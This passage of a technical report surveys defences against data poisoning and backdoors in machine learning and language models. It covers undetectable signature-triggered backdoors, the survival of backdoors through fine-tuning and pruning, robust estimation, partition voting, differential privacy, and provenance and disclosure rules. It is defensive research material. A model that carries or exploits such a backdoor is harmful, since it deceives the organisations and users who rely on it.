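The detectors so far fail for practical reasons. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that some backdoors are out of reach of any practical test. Their attacker is a dishonest company that trains a model for a client. It keeps a secret key, with which it can change almost any input slightly and get the answer it wants. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test $D$ that runs in a reasonable time,

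$$\big|\Pr[D(\text{clean model})=1]-\Pr[D(\text{backdoored model})=1]\big|$$

is negligibly small.

One method works for any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a step that reads the last digits of certain pixels and checks whether they form a valid signature for the rest of the picture. If they do, the model gives the answer the company chose. A client without the key can't find an input on which the altered and original models differ, because that would amount to forging a signature. This guarantee assumes that the signature scheme is secure and that the client can only submit inputs and see the answers. Someone who reads the program might notice the extra step.

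The stronger construction hides the tampering even from a client who has the whole model and its training data. It applies to a simpler kind of model, which draws random wave-shaped functions of the input and learns only how to combine them. The company follows the prescribed training exactly but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Telling these numbers from properly drawn ones is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe that those problems are infeasible to solve, though nobody has proved it. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for a random network with one hidden layer, based on a different assumption about which problems are hard.

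Neither of the stronger proofs covers the deep networks in common use or a backdoor planted by poisoning. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that poisoning would probably leave traces, citing the spectral method as one reason. The theorem applies to an organisation that accepts a model from a contractor it does not trust. Testing the finished model cannot rule out a backdoor, but the organisation could supply the random numbers used in training and demand a proof that the contractor trained the model correctly. Producing such a proof still takes considerably more computation than the training itself.

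Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that attackers who can only poison data cannot plant a backdoor whose trigger rule is too hard to learn. The proof assumes that a secret rule decides which inputs count as triggers, and that this rule affects training only through the labels of the poisoned examples. If training on those examples produces a working backdoor, the model has learned to tell triggers from other inputs. A defender with an equal number of labelled examples could therefore run the same training and recover the rule.

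Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agree with this. Both the attack and the recovery worked when the secret was a single position in the input, and both stayed at chance when recovering the secret meant solving a standard cryptographic problem. The proof assumes that the defender already has inputs that trigger the backdoor, and it does not help them find out whether a model has one. In practice, those inputs come from testers who happened to provoke the behaviour or from an incident in which the backdoor has already caused harm.

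## Training methods that tolerate corrupted data

An engineer who cannot find the bad examples can still try to limit the harm they do. Suppose that a sensor has given 100 readings of 10, and that someone replaces five of them with 1,000. The mean becomes

$$\frac{95\times10+5\times1{,}000}{100}=59.5,$$

but the median, the middle value of the sorted list, stays at 10. Nobody had to work out which readings were false. The median would still be 10 if the false readings were a billion, and it fails only when about half the readings are false. Ordinary training minimises an average loss, so it has the same weakness as the mean.

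### What robust estimation guarantees

Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, model contamination as an attacker who sees all $n$ data points and replaces up to $\varepsilon n$ of them with any values, where $\varepsilon < 1/2$. An estimator is *robust* if its error stays below a stated limit whatever the attacker does.

That limit can't be zero, because real readings vary and an attacker can make false readings look like ordinary variation. Suppose the true readings follow a normal distribution and 5% of the data are false. Two such distributions with means 0.13 standard deviations apart can produce exactly the same contaminated data if the attacker chooses the false readings to make up the difference. No method could then determine which distribution was the true one, even with unlimited data. For normal data, the unavoidable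 error is proportional to $\varepsilon$, the fraction of data that are false. If analysts know only that the standard deviation is at most $\sigma$, the error is proportional to $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$, which is larger when $\varepsilon$ is small.

Estimating an average from corrupted data is harder when each data point consists of many numbers, as a picture does. An engineer could take the median at each position separately. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data points is corrupted, each median would be off by roughly $\varepsilon$ standard deviations, and over $d$ positions these errors can add up to a distance of about $\varepsilon\sqrt d$. With 5% contamination and 10,000 positions, each median would be off by about 0.05 standard deviations, and the total error could be about 5.

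Deleting the points farthest from the mean does not solve this. When each point consists of 10,000 numbers, an ordinary point lies about $\sqrt{10{,}000}=100$ standard deviations from the mean, because many small deviations add up. An attacker can put all the false points at that distance in a single direction, so that none of them looks unusual on its own. If 5% of the points are false, they move the mean by $0.05\times100=5$ standard deviations.

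Statisticians have long known that the Tukey median avoids error that grows with the number of dimensions, but it is infeasible to compute in general. The efficient alternatives tolerated a smaller share of bad data as the number of dimensions grew. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) gave the first efficient methods whose error does not depend on the number of dimensions. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) developed versions meant for everyday use.

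One of these methods, filtering, relies on a side effect of the attack. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the points moves the mean by $\Delta$ in some direction, those points must lie about $\Delta/\varepsilon$ away in that direction, so they add at least

$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}\right)^2=\frac{\Delta^2}{\varepsilon}$$

to the variance along it. In the example, that is $25/0.05=500$, where the normal variance is 1. Like the spectral method of Tran and colleagues, the program finds the direction with the most variance and removes points that lie too far out along it, but it repeats this until no direction varies too much. It then returns the mean of the remaining points. Some false points may survive, but only if they hardly affect the mean.

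The guarantee covers only the mean, so filtering is of little use against a backdoor planted with a few hundred documents among millions, because so few documents barely change any average. The filter also depends on assumptions about how the clean data vary. If these are wrong, it may remove genuine but unusual examples, as other detectors may.

### Partition aggregation

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split the training data into $k$ parts, train one model on each part, and take the class with the most votes as the answer. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on that example's content, so adding an example never moves another one to a different part. For images, they add up the pixel values and use the remainder after division by $k$.

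An attacker who adds or removes one example changes one part, and so at most one vote. The worst case is a model that switches from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the winner has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, the winner is still ahead after $r$ such changes as long as

$$n_1-r>n_2+r.$$

Suppose that 1,000 models, each trained on a separate part of the data, cast 600 votes for "truck" and 350 for "tank". If 124 models switch from "truck" to "tank", "truck" still wins by 476 to 474. If 125 switch, the vote is tied at 475 each, and "truck" wins only if the rule for ties favours it. Adding or removing one example affects only one model, so the result has a certificate, a proof that it cannot change, for 124 such corruptions, or 125 if the rule favours "truck". Altering an example can affect two models, because the altered version may move to a different part,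 so the certificate covers only 62 alterations.

The proof makes no assumption about what the corrupted examples contain. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the proof also covers backdoors planted through training data. But each certificate applies to only one input, so a picture with a mark painted on it needs its own vote count.

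Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs. The last column gives the number of added or removed examples at which half the test images are still both correctly classified and certified.

| Dataset | Models | Examples per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Corrupted examples withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
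| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

The method does well on digits, which a model can learn from a few dozen examples. On CIFAR-10 the vote is right 70% of the time, while the networks that Tran and colleagues trained on the whole dataset were right 92% to 93% of the time. In return, half the images are safe against nine corrupted examples out of 50,000, far fewer than the 250 that Tran and colleagues used. Adding models does not help on CIFAR-10, because each one then learns from so little data that the models disagree.

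Much less accuracy is lost if only the labels are in doubt. Each model can then learn general features from all the pictures without their labels, and use only the labels in its own part of the data. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi reached 89.0% accuracy, and the predictions for half the test images withstood 392 changed labels. This method would suit an agency that takes its own satellite pictures but sends them to outside labellers. Unlike loss correction, it does not require knowing how often labels are wrong.

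Later work has improved the certificates, for instance by using each example in several models, as in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022). *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a model needs $n$ clean examples to learn something, a dataset of $N$ examples can tolerate only about $N/n$ poisoned ones. If that is true, partition aggregation with the most data-efficient training method is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, and much larger certificates would require models that learn from fewer examples.

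This method is far from being able to protect pretraining. To withstand the 250 documents in the experiment by Souly and colleagues, the winner must lead by about 500 votes, which takes at least 500 models. If a corpus of 260 billion tokens were split equally among them, each would get 520 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model of 26 million parameters, one five-hundredth the size of the model that Souly and colleagues trained on the whole corpus.

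### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits the effect of every single example on the finished model. Researchers developed it to stop models from revealing personal data, but the same limit restrains a poisoned example. Let $M$ be a training method that uses random noise. It is differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example, and any set $S$ of possible models,

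$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\alpha}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta.$$

A small $\alpha$ (written as $\varepsilon$ in most papers) means strong protection, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions. The usual technique caps each example's contribution to a training step and then adds noise to the total.

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, worked out what this means for an attacker. If $\delta$ is zero, each further poisoned example multiplies the limit by $e^\alpha$. Suppose that training on clean data has a chance $p$ of producing a model that does what the attacker wants. With $m$ poisoned examples, the chance is at most

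$$e^{m\alpha}\,p .$$

If $p$ is 0.001 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, ten poisoned examples raise the limit to 0.0027 and fifty raise it to 0.15. Seventy raise it above 1, so it no longer guarantees anything. With $\alpha=2$, four examples are enough to do this. Preventing 250 documents from raising the chance more than tenfold would require an $\alpha$ of about 0.009, and therefore a great deal of noise.

Most differentially private training of large networks uses a $\delta$ above zero, which weakens the guarantee. The proof then no longer rules out complete success for an attacker who changes enough examples. In experiments with simple models, Ma, Zhu and Hsu found that attacks worked once they poisoned enough of the data but did less damage than the limit allows, so either the defence is stronger than the proof shows or better attacks exist.

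*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model with 1 billion parameters that Google trained with differential privacy from the start. Its developers warn that using the method only in fine-tuning gives a false sense of security, because it leaves the pretraining data unprotected. They also acknowledge that the model is less capable than models trained without differential privacy.

The loss shows up in factual accuracy. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured the share of correct claims in the models' answers. On a set of science topics, VaultGemma averaged 39.5%, against 50.4% for Gemma 3, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and 39.1% for GPT-2, from 2019. VaultGemma is based on an older design than Gemma 3, so private training may not account for the whole difference. But some loss is expected, because the noise hides rare truths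 as well as rare falsehoods. If only three documents mention a new missile unit, a model that no single document can influence much will probably not learn about it.

### Repair after training

An organisation that suspects a backdoor in a finished model can try to remove it. Li and colleagues note that such defences usually assume that the defender has full access to the model and a small clean dataset. The simplest defence is to fine-tune the model on that dataset.

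*Pruning* removes parts of the network. Fine-Pruning runs the model on clean data, deletes the neurons with the lowest average activity, and fine-tunes the rest, on the theory that neurons serving a backdoor are idle when the trigger is absent. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) uses for comparison a version that deletes as many neurons as it can, up to 95%, without lowering the score on clean data by more than 2.5%, and then trains on 1,000 clean examples.

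Pruning and fine-tuning have not reliably removed backdoors. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that in the original Fine-Pruning study, either method alone could fail where the combination worked. In its experiments on agents, later fine-tuning erased some backdoors, weakened or rerouted others, and left some unchanged. This agrees with the earlier finding that a backdoor in computer commands survived training on conversation. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) cites a similar case from 2024, in which models kept inserting security holes into code after safety training. In one setup they did so slightly more often than before, perhaps by chance.

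Even fine-tuning on a large amount of clean data may not remove a backdoor. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) planted one in a retriever, the component that picks documents for a search system, and then tried to remove it with up to 30 rounds of fine-tuning on 27,500 clean examples. With or without first pruning 30% of the retriever, adding the trigger to questions still lowered the system's score by 29 to 30 points on one set of questions and 23 to 24 points on another.

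Heavier pruning can remove the model's abilities along with the backdoor. In one of the tests in *ToxScreen* (2026), it cut the backdoor's success rate to about 2%, but the model's score on a multiple-choice general-knowledge exam fell to about 30%, when guessing would give 25%. Removing whole components worked better against backdoors that suppress refusals. In *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2025) compared six ways to choose which components to remove when the trigger is unknown. The best choice depended on whether the trigger was a sentence structure or a writing style, which a defender would not know.

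Repair is more precise when the defender has information about the trigger. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) reports that a backdoor can correspond to a single direction in a model's internal representations, and edits the parameters to remove it. Deleting the whole direction made the model less safe, because it overlaps with directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests. A revised version of the method keeps the overlapping part. In tests against six attacks, this version had the lowest attack success rate of the methods compared, and it completely removed one attack that injected code.

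Deleting the known poisoned examples and training again fails if other poisoned examples remain in the data, according to Schoepf and Foster's *Potion* (2024). If an attacker planted 500 documents and investigators found 200, the remaining 300 would be more than enough to plant the gibberish backdoor again. Schoepf and Foster instead adjust the trained model, using the known examples to remove the effect of the unknown ones as well. Their method lowered accuracy by 1.41% on average, compared with 5.68% for the method they built on. But such "unlearning" is not dependable even when every poisoned example is known. *MUBox* (2025) tested several methods under that condition and found that their success varied greatly with the type of attack and its setting.

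### Guarantees for language models

A vote is harder to certify when the models write text, because a change to one token affects all the later ones, and two models may give the same answer in different words. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) addresses the first problem by having all the models vote on each token before any of them continues. For the second, it distinguishes *stability*, meaning that no token of the answer can change, from *validity*, meaning that the attacker cannot produce a particular harmful output. Changing "You should" to "To clean", for example, breaks stability but does no harm.

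Their largest test used an agent that chooses among software tools. They divided 50,000 fine-tuning examples into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a separate copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each. For the median request, an attacker would have to corrupt 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent call a different tool. The highest possible figure is 250, so the copies must have voted almost unanimously.

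The agent picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. That comparison does not show how much better a single model trained on all 50,000 examples would have done. Each answer took 150 seconds on one graphics processor, instead of 0.3, because the processor had to run all the copies in turn. Running them in parallel would restore the speed but require far more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made answers about six times faster but lowered accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163 examples.

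Certificates for ordinary conversation are much weaker. Ghitu and Wicker split a set of human preferences into 20 parts and trained three models of 1 to 4 billion parameters on them. With nine corrupted examples, they could guarantee the first token of the answer for 10% to 46% of prompts, or 42% to 62% with a more complex voting rule. Guarantees against a specific harmful answer held more often.

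The vote also helped against attacks much too large for any certificate to cover. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, one attack succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.7% against the vote. At that level every part of the data contains poison, so the proof offers no guarantee, but each model is trained on only about a twentieth of the poisoned examples.

All these certificates cover only the data used after pretraining. The 500 copies in the tool experiment began as the same model, so a backdoor from its pretraining corpus would be in every copy that votes. VaultGemma was pretrained with differential privacy, but its guarantee covers only a small number of poisoned documents. Neither approach therefore offers a useful guarantee against 250 poisoned documents in a large language model's corpus. Certificates are more realistic for the systems that Xiang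 and colleagues studied, because those systems vote over only a small number of retrieved documents when answering.

### When the majority is wrong

The methods in this section assume that the sound data outweigh the corrupted data, but they differ in how much corruption they tolerate. A median tolerates corruption in just under half of its values, but partition aggregation can fail with far less. If a million examples are split among 1,000 models, 501 corrupted examples (about 0.05% of the data), each in a different part, could in the worst case control the majority vote.

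The assumption also fails without an attacker. In the earlier example of trucks under camouflage nets, labellers called 60% of them tanks. If an engineer divides those pictures among 1,000 models and each model gets enough of them, most models will learn from a similar mixture of labels and answer "tank". A vote of 1,000 to 0 would get the highest possible certificate, which covers 499 or 500 corrupted examples, but the answer would still be wrong. The certificate proves only that a few changes to the data would not have changed the answer, not that the answer is correct.

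For intelligence work it may make more sense to count sources than examples, because an attacker who controls one supplier can corrupt thousands of its records at once. An engineer could train a separate model on each supplier's data and have the models vote. With 20 suppliers and a vote of 14 to 5, the answer would stand even if four suppliers were dishonest, however many records each supplied. The models would be weaker, since some suppliers have little data or cover only one region.

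This certificate also depends on knowing which supplier each record came from. If one organisation secretly owns five of the 20 suppliers, it controls more votes than the certificate allows for. An outsider who can put false supplier names on records can place corrupted records in every part.

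## Recording and verifying where data came from

The name of a record's supplier often disappears without any attacker, because the ordinary ways of sharing data leave such details behind.

### How origins get lost

Suppose a ministry publishes a satellite picture of an airfield with the date and the satellite's name. A university adds the picture to a dataset but keeps those details in a separate file, which is left behind when someone copies the pictures to another repository. A company merges that copy with fifty other datasets, renames the pictures and releases everything under the licence it uses for its own software. Meanwhile, a web crawler saves the same picture from a blog and records the blog's address as the source. A language model then writes captions for the whole collection, and nobody records that a machine wrote them. Every pixel may still be correct, but a developer who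 downloads the collection cannot find out how old the picture is or who or what wrote its caption.

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of machine learning and legal experts, has measured part of this loss. Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, examined 44 popular collections of fine-tuning data containing 1,858 datasets. They looked for the licence each dataset's creators had chosen and compared it with the entry on three websites where developers find datasets. Licences are a good test of record-keeping because copying a dataset should not change its licence, though they do not show whether the data are true.

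| Website | Datasets with no licence on the site | Entries that permit commercial use | Auditors agreed | Auditors found no licence | Auditors found a restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 519 | 349 | 112 | 58 |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 462 | 176 | 164 | 122 |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 351 | 313 | 31 | 7 |

The auditors found licences elsewhere for 60% to 69% of the blank entries, depending on the website. On Hugging Face, they agreed with only 38% of the entries that listed a licence permitting commercial use. Contributors had often mistakenly listed the licence for a repository's code as the licence for the data.

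Mahari and colleagues report that 29% of GitHub's entries, 27% of Hugging Face's and 16% of Papers with Code's were too permissive. These figures include blank entries for datasets that have restrictions. Entries that permitted commercial use despite a restriction make up only 3%, 7% and 0.4% of all the datasets, respectively.

The original sources of the text were harder to recover. Large collections usually cite a paper for each dataset instead of listing its sources, so volunteers went through about 500 papers by hand. Even then, 7.0% of the datasets drew on web pages that the datasets' creators had not identified. Models had generated 45.5% of the datasets restricted to non-commercial or academic use, compared with about 13% of the others.

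The audit covered popular fine-tuning datasets in 2023, so its rates may not apply to pretraining corpora or to the same websites today. The Initiative has since studied speech and video datasets and the limits that websites place on crawlers.

### Hashes, hash trees and signatures

Engineers who record exactly what data they received can at least detect later changes. Suppose a labeller gives four pictures the labels "truck", "tank", "bus" and "truck", but the second picture actually shows a truck.

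Let $H$ be a hash function and let $\|$ mean joining two pieces of data end to end. The curator first computes a hash for each picture together with its label, $h_i=H(\text{picture}_i\,\|\,\text{label}_i)$. A *hash tree* then combines the hashes in pairs until one is left:

$$h_{12}=H(h_1\,\|\,h_2),\qquad h_{34}=H(h_3\,\|\,h_4),\qquad r=H(h_{12}\,\|\,h_{34}).$$

The last hash, $r$, is the *root*. It depends on every picture and every label, and nobody knows a practical way to find different data with the same root.

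A single hash of the whole file would also reveal a change, but the tree lets a user check one record without the rest. To check the third picture, a user needs only the picture, its label, $h_4$, $h_{12}$ and the root. In a dataset of a million records, about the number of objects in xView, the user would need 20 hashes besides the root. If two copies of the dataset have different roots, engineers can compare the trees branch by branch from the top and quickly find the record that differs.

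An intruder who can replace both the data and the root $r$ can hide a change to the data. A *digital signature* prevents this. The curator has two mathematically linked keys, one secret and one public, and uses the secret key to compute a signature for $r$. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches. An intruder who changes a label can compute the new root but cannot sign it without the secret key.

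| Picture | What happens | Does the check pass? | Is the label right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The label "truck" stays as it was | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | The curator signs the wrong label "tank" | Yes | No |
| 2 | An expert later corrects it to "truck" | No | Yes |
| 3 | After the signing, an intruder changes "bus" to "tank" | No | No |

A signature check rejects an expert's correction as well as an intruder's change, because both alter the data after it was signed. The expert has to sign a new version. NSA and its partner agencies recommend that whoever revises a dataset sign the revision, and that engineers store a permanently cropped or resized picture as a new entry with a note of the change. They also want the record of changes to be append-only, so that nobody can quietly rewrite an earlier entry. If the database fails its check at the start of a training run, engineers should stop the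 run and audit the database.

A valid signature shows only that someone with the secret key signed this version. An intruder who steals the key can sign false records, which will then pass verification. An intruder can also supply last year's dataset with its genuine signature, so the signed data should include a version number and a date, and users need another way to learn which version is current. Users must also know that the public key belongs to the curator. Usually a *certificate authority*, an organisation that checks identities and signs statements about keys, vouches for this.

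Signatures stop an outsider from rigging the vote among suppliers by putting false supplier names on records. But an organisation that secretly owns five suppliers can still cast five votes, because it has a valid key for each.

### Fixed hashes on a changing web

Hashes are most useful for datasets that consist only of web addresses. Carlini and colleagues showed that someone who buys an expired domain can replace the original material at its addresses. According to the NSA, gaining enough control over such a dataset to poison it effectively often costs roughly $1,000, and as little as $60 for COYO-700M, a large list of pictures. If the dataset's compiler publishes a hash of each file, a replaced file will not match its hash and users can discard it.

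The same rule discards a picture that a website has compressed to save space, or a page that now shows a different advertisement. Two nearly identical files have completely different hashes, so a user cannot loosen the check to allow small changes. Suppose a list has a million pictures, of which 100,000 have changed harmlessly and attackers have replaced 50. The check rejects all 100,050, and only about one rejected picture in 2,000 is malicious. A developer may accept losing a tenth of the list, but the losses will probably fall most heavily on websites whose owners still update them.

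A program that compares how two pictures look would accept the compressed one, but it would probably also accept one altered with a tool like Nightshade, which makes changes that people hardly notice. A compiler who distributes the files themselves avoids the problem but needs far more storage and the right to copy the material. As a compromise, the agencies suggest that the compiler periodically download the listed files again and inspect any that have changed.

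Wikipedia needs different protection because its text is supposed to change. The agencies recommend copying its pages in random order, or holding back recent edits until volunteers have reviewed them, so that a malicious edit has to survive longer to be copied. An ordinary web crawl has no approved earlier version to compare with, so they suggest relying on agreement between websites, for instance by using a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many of them. That makes an attack by one website harder, but a group like the Pravda network has many websites of its own. The agencies advise organisations not to use web-crawled data for now if they can't check it properly.

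### Four kinds of provenance record

The oldest kind of record is a written description of the dataset. The datasheet, a widely known format, covers why people made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and processed it, what it is for, and who distributes and maintains it. A datasheet for the vehicle pictures could record that labellers wrote "truck" when they were unsure. But each datasheet is written for one dataset, and hundreds of them are hard to combine. Mahari and colleagues therefore propose a structured version, the Data Provenance Card, which developers can search with a program and combine when they merge datasets.

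A *data bill of materials* lists the datasets used to train a model and their versions, much as software suppliers list the components in their products. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a fuller record that includes each source, how the data was collected, any restrictions, the rules for filtering and removing duplicates, and the version used in training. It would also record who approved the training run and who waived a rule for a particular source. Investigators who trace a backdoor to one website could then see which models were trained on its pages and why the developer accepted them.

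*Content credentials* are signed metadata attached to a media file, such as a picture or video. They can record where the file came from, what tools were used to make it and how it was edited. The NSA cautions that credentials do not establish whether the content is true. For example, a photograph of an inflatable decoy tank can carry a valid credential from the camera that took it. Users must also trust the authority that vouches for the signing key and the key's holder, who may be a photographer, a software company or a camera maker.

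Altering a picture's credential breaks its signature, but deleting the credential leaves an ordinary picture with nothing to check. Credentials can also be lost by accident. Many websites drop metadata when they convert an uploaded picture, screenshots don't copy the original's metadata, and a program that cuts satellite images into tiles may write only the pixels. A missing credential is therefore weak evidence of forgery, and rejecting every picture without one would exclude most existing archives. An invisible watermark may survive some of these steps and link the picture to a stored copy of its credential. Models can also be used to guess missing origins, but *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) warns that they may fabricate them.

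Companies show some sign of adopting marks for machine-made material. Since August 2026, EU law has required machine-readable marks on content that AI systems generate or alter. More than 180 organisations had signed a voluntary code on how to comply, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). These signatures are commitments, though, and do not show how many files still carry a mark when a crawler finds them.

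The fourth kind of record is a proof about the training itself. A developer first publishes the root of a hash tree for the dataset, which commits the developer to the data without revealing them. After training, the developer supplies a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets a checker confirm that a computation followed stated rules without seeing its secret inputs. "Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs" proposes using such proofs to show which batches of the declared data the developer used in fine-tuning and which updates those batches produced. This would help an organisation that does not trust its contractor, the situation Goldwasser and colleagues considered. "Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs" acknowledges that a proof of training means little without credible claims about the data.

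| Record | What it contains | Whom or what a user must trust | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | How and why people built a dataset | Its writer | Anything the writer did not know or left out |
| Data bill of materials | Datasets and versions in a model | The developer who compiles it | A missing ingredient, or errors inside a listed dataset |
| Content credential | Origin and edits of one media file | The key holder and the certificate authority | A staged scene, or a missing credential |
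| Proof of training | A link between a training run and declared data | The mathematics and software behind the proof | The declared data |

Without these records, an investigator can look for traces of the training data in the finished model. *idSCD* (2026) describes a method for this, which requires access to the model's internals. Its tests covered 27 combinations of training data for classifying emotions, medical texts and writers' native languages. The results are statistical evidence, not proof, that a developer used a particular dataset. According to the paper, the method could also expose confidential facts about the data, which is a serious drawback for an intelligence agency whose datasets are secret.

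### The joint guidance of May 2025

Several of the recommendations above come from *AI Data Security*, published by the NSA, the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and cyber security agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It covers three areas of risk: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and drift. It also lists ten general practices, which the right-hand column sorts by what they mainly protect against.

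| Practice | Main protection |
|---|---|
| 1. Use reliable sources and track provenance | False data and tampering |
| 2. Check hashes after storage and transport | Tampering |
| 3. Sign datasets and revisions | Tampering |
| 4. Use trusted computing infrastructure | Tampering and disclosure |
| 5. Classify data and control access | Tampering and disclosure |
| 6. Encrypt data | Disclosure |
| 7. Store data on certified devices | Tampering and disclosure |
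| 8. Use privacy-preserving techniques | Disclosure |
| 9. Delete data securely | Disclosure |
| 10. Repeat risk assessments | Whatever risks the assessors include |

Only the first practice, using accurate data from authoritative sources where possible, directly concerns whether the data are true. It is of limited help to an analyst whose only source on a new missile unit is an anonymous post. An organisation could follow the second to ninth practices perfectly and still train a model on the wrong label in the four-picture dataset.

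In their more detailed advice on the three risk areas, the agencies do more to address whether data is true. They recommend fact-checking, comparing data with other sources, removing inaccurate material, checking for missing metadata and regularly auditing training data. But they concede that they cannot yet prescribe precise methods for filtering web-scale data. They suggest that buyers ask for a certificate that a dataset or model is free of known compromised data, but this would not cover an undiscovered backdoor.

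The agencies recommend adding enough clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. Five months later, Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor however much clean text surrounded them, which makes this advice look weaker. More clean data can still help against general degradation or a false fact that other documents contradict.

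The agencies also suggest that a gradual change in a system's performance probably indicates drift, while an abrupt one more likely indicates an attack. But one of their examples of drift is a switch from miles to kilometres in the incoming data, which would be abrupt. An attacker can also make changes slowly, as with a ship's false position, and a backdoor may cause no visible change until someone uses the trigger. Investigators can use the speed of a change to decide which cause to check first, but not to rule out the other.

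The guidance gives no figures on how many organisations follow its recommendations. Evidence of adoption is easier to find for public documentation.

### What developers disclose

Public documentation is patchy and does not reliably improve from one model to the next. A study of model documentation on Hugging Face, cited in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), found that only 44.2% of models had a model card, a short public description of the model.

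*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) examined how disclosure about pretraining changes between releases. It applied 24 yes-or-no criteria to 41 models, or groups of related models, from 17 families. The sample includes only models that anyone could download, which leaves out closed commercial systems. The 14 whose developers also released training code and data resources met 16.1 criteria on average, and the other 27 met 5.2. Dividing the sample this way accounts for part of the gap, because some criteria concern the same code and data.

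They then compared successive releases in ten families. The score fell in 11 of 24 comparisons, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. Meta's first Llama report listed its data sources and the share of each, but later reports contained no equivalent list. Llama 3.1 described its data processing more fully than Llama 2 did, so its total rose from 6 to 8 even though it disclosed less about languages.

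Of the 41 entries, 37 gave the size of the training data in enough detail, but only two did so for the mix of languages and three for the mix of subjects. None met the criterion on overlap between training and test data, which readers need to judge whether test scores reflect leakage. Islam and Zaman count partial information as a failure, so a developer that failed a criterion may still have disclosed something or done the underlying work. A language model made the first assessment, and both authors then checked every entry, though not independently of each other.

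### The EU's public summary

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of *general-purpose AI models*, the versatile models behind chatbots and many other products, to publish a summary of the content used to train them. The rule has applied since 2 August 2025 and covers open-source models. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the rule since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

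The form that providers must complete is in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The required detail depends on the source:

| Source of training data | What the provider must disclose |
|---|---|
| Large public datasets | Name and link |
| Data licensed from rights holders | That such licences exist, and whether they cover text, images, sound or video |
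| Other private datasets | Names if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Pages the provider scraped | Crawlers, dates, types of content and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
| Users' data | Which of the provider's services supplied them |
| Machine-generated data | The models that produced them |

Small companies may list the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type in the training set. Providers must also say when they last collected data, describe the languages, and explain how they respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

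The summary mainly serves copyright holders and other people who want to enforce their rights, and it allows only coarse checks of data integrity. Providers report the amount of text by ticking one of three boxes, and the middle one covers 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. They don't have to give the proportions of the sources or publish any hashes. A provider that uses a ready-made web crawl can name the crawl without listing its domains. A website with a few hundred poisoned documents could easily fall outside the top 10%. The mandatory part of the form also doesn't cover documents that a model only retrieves while answering questions.

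The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the form correctly, but it does not check individual works. If investigators later find that a public dataset was poisoned, the completed forms should still show which providers used it, as long as the dataset was large enough to name.

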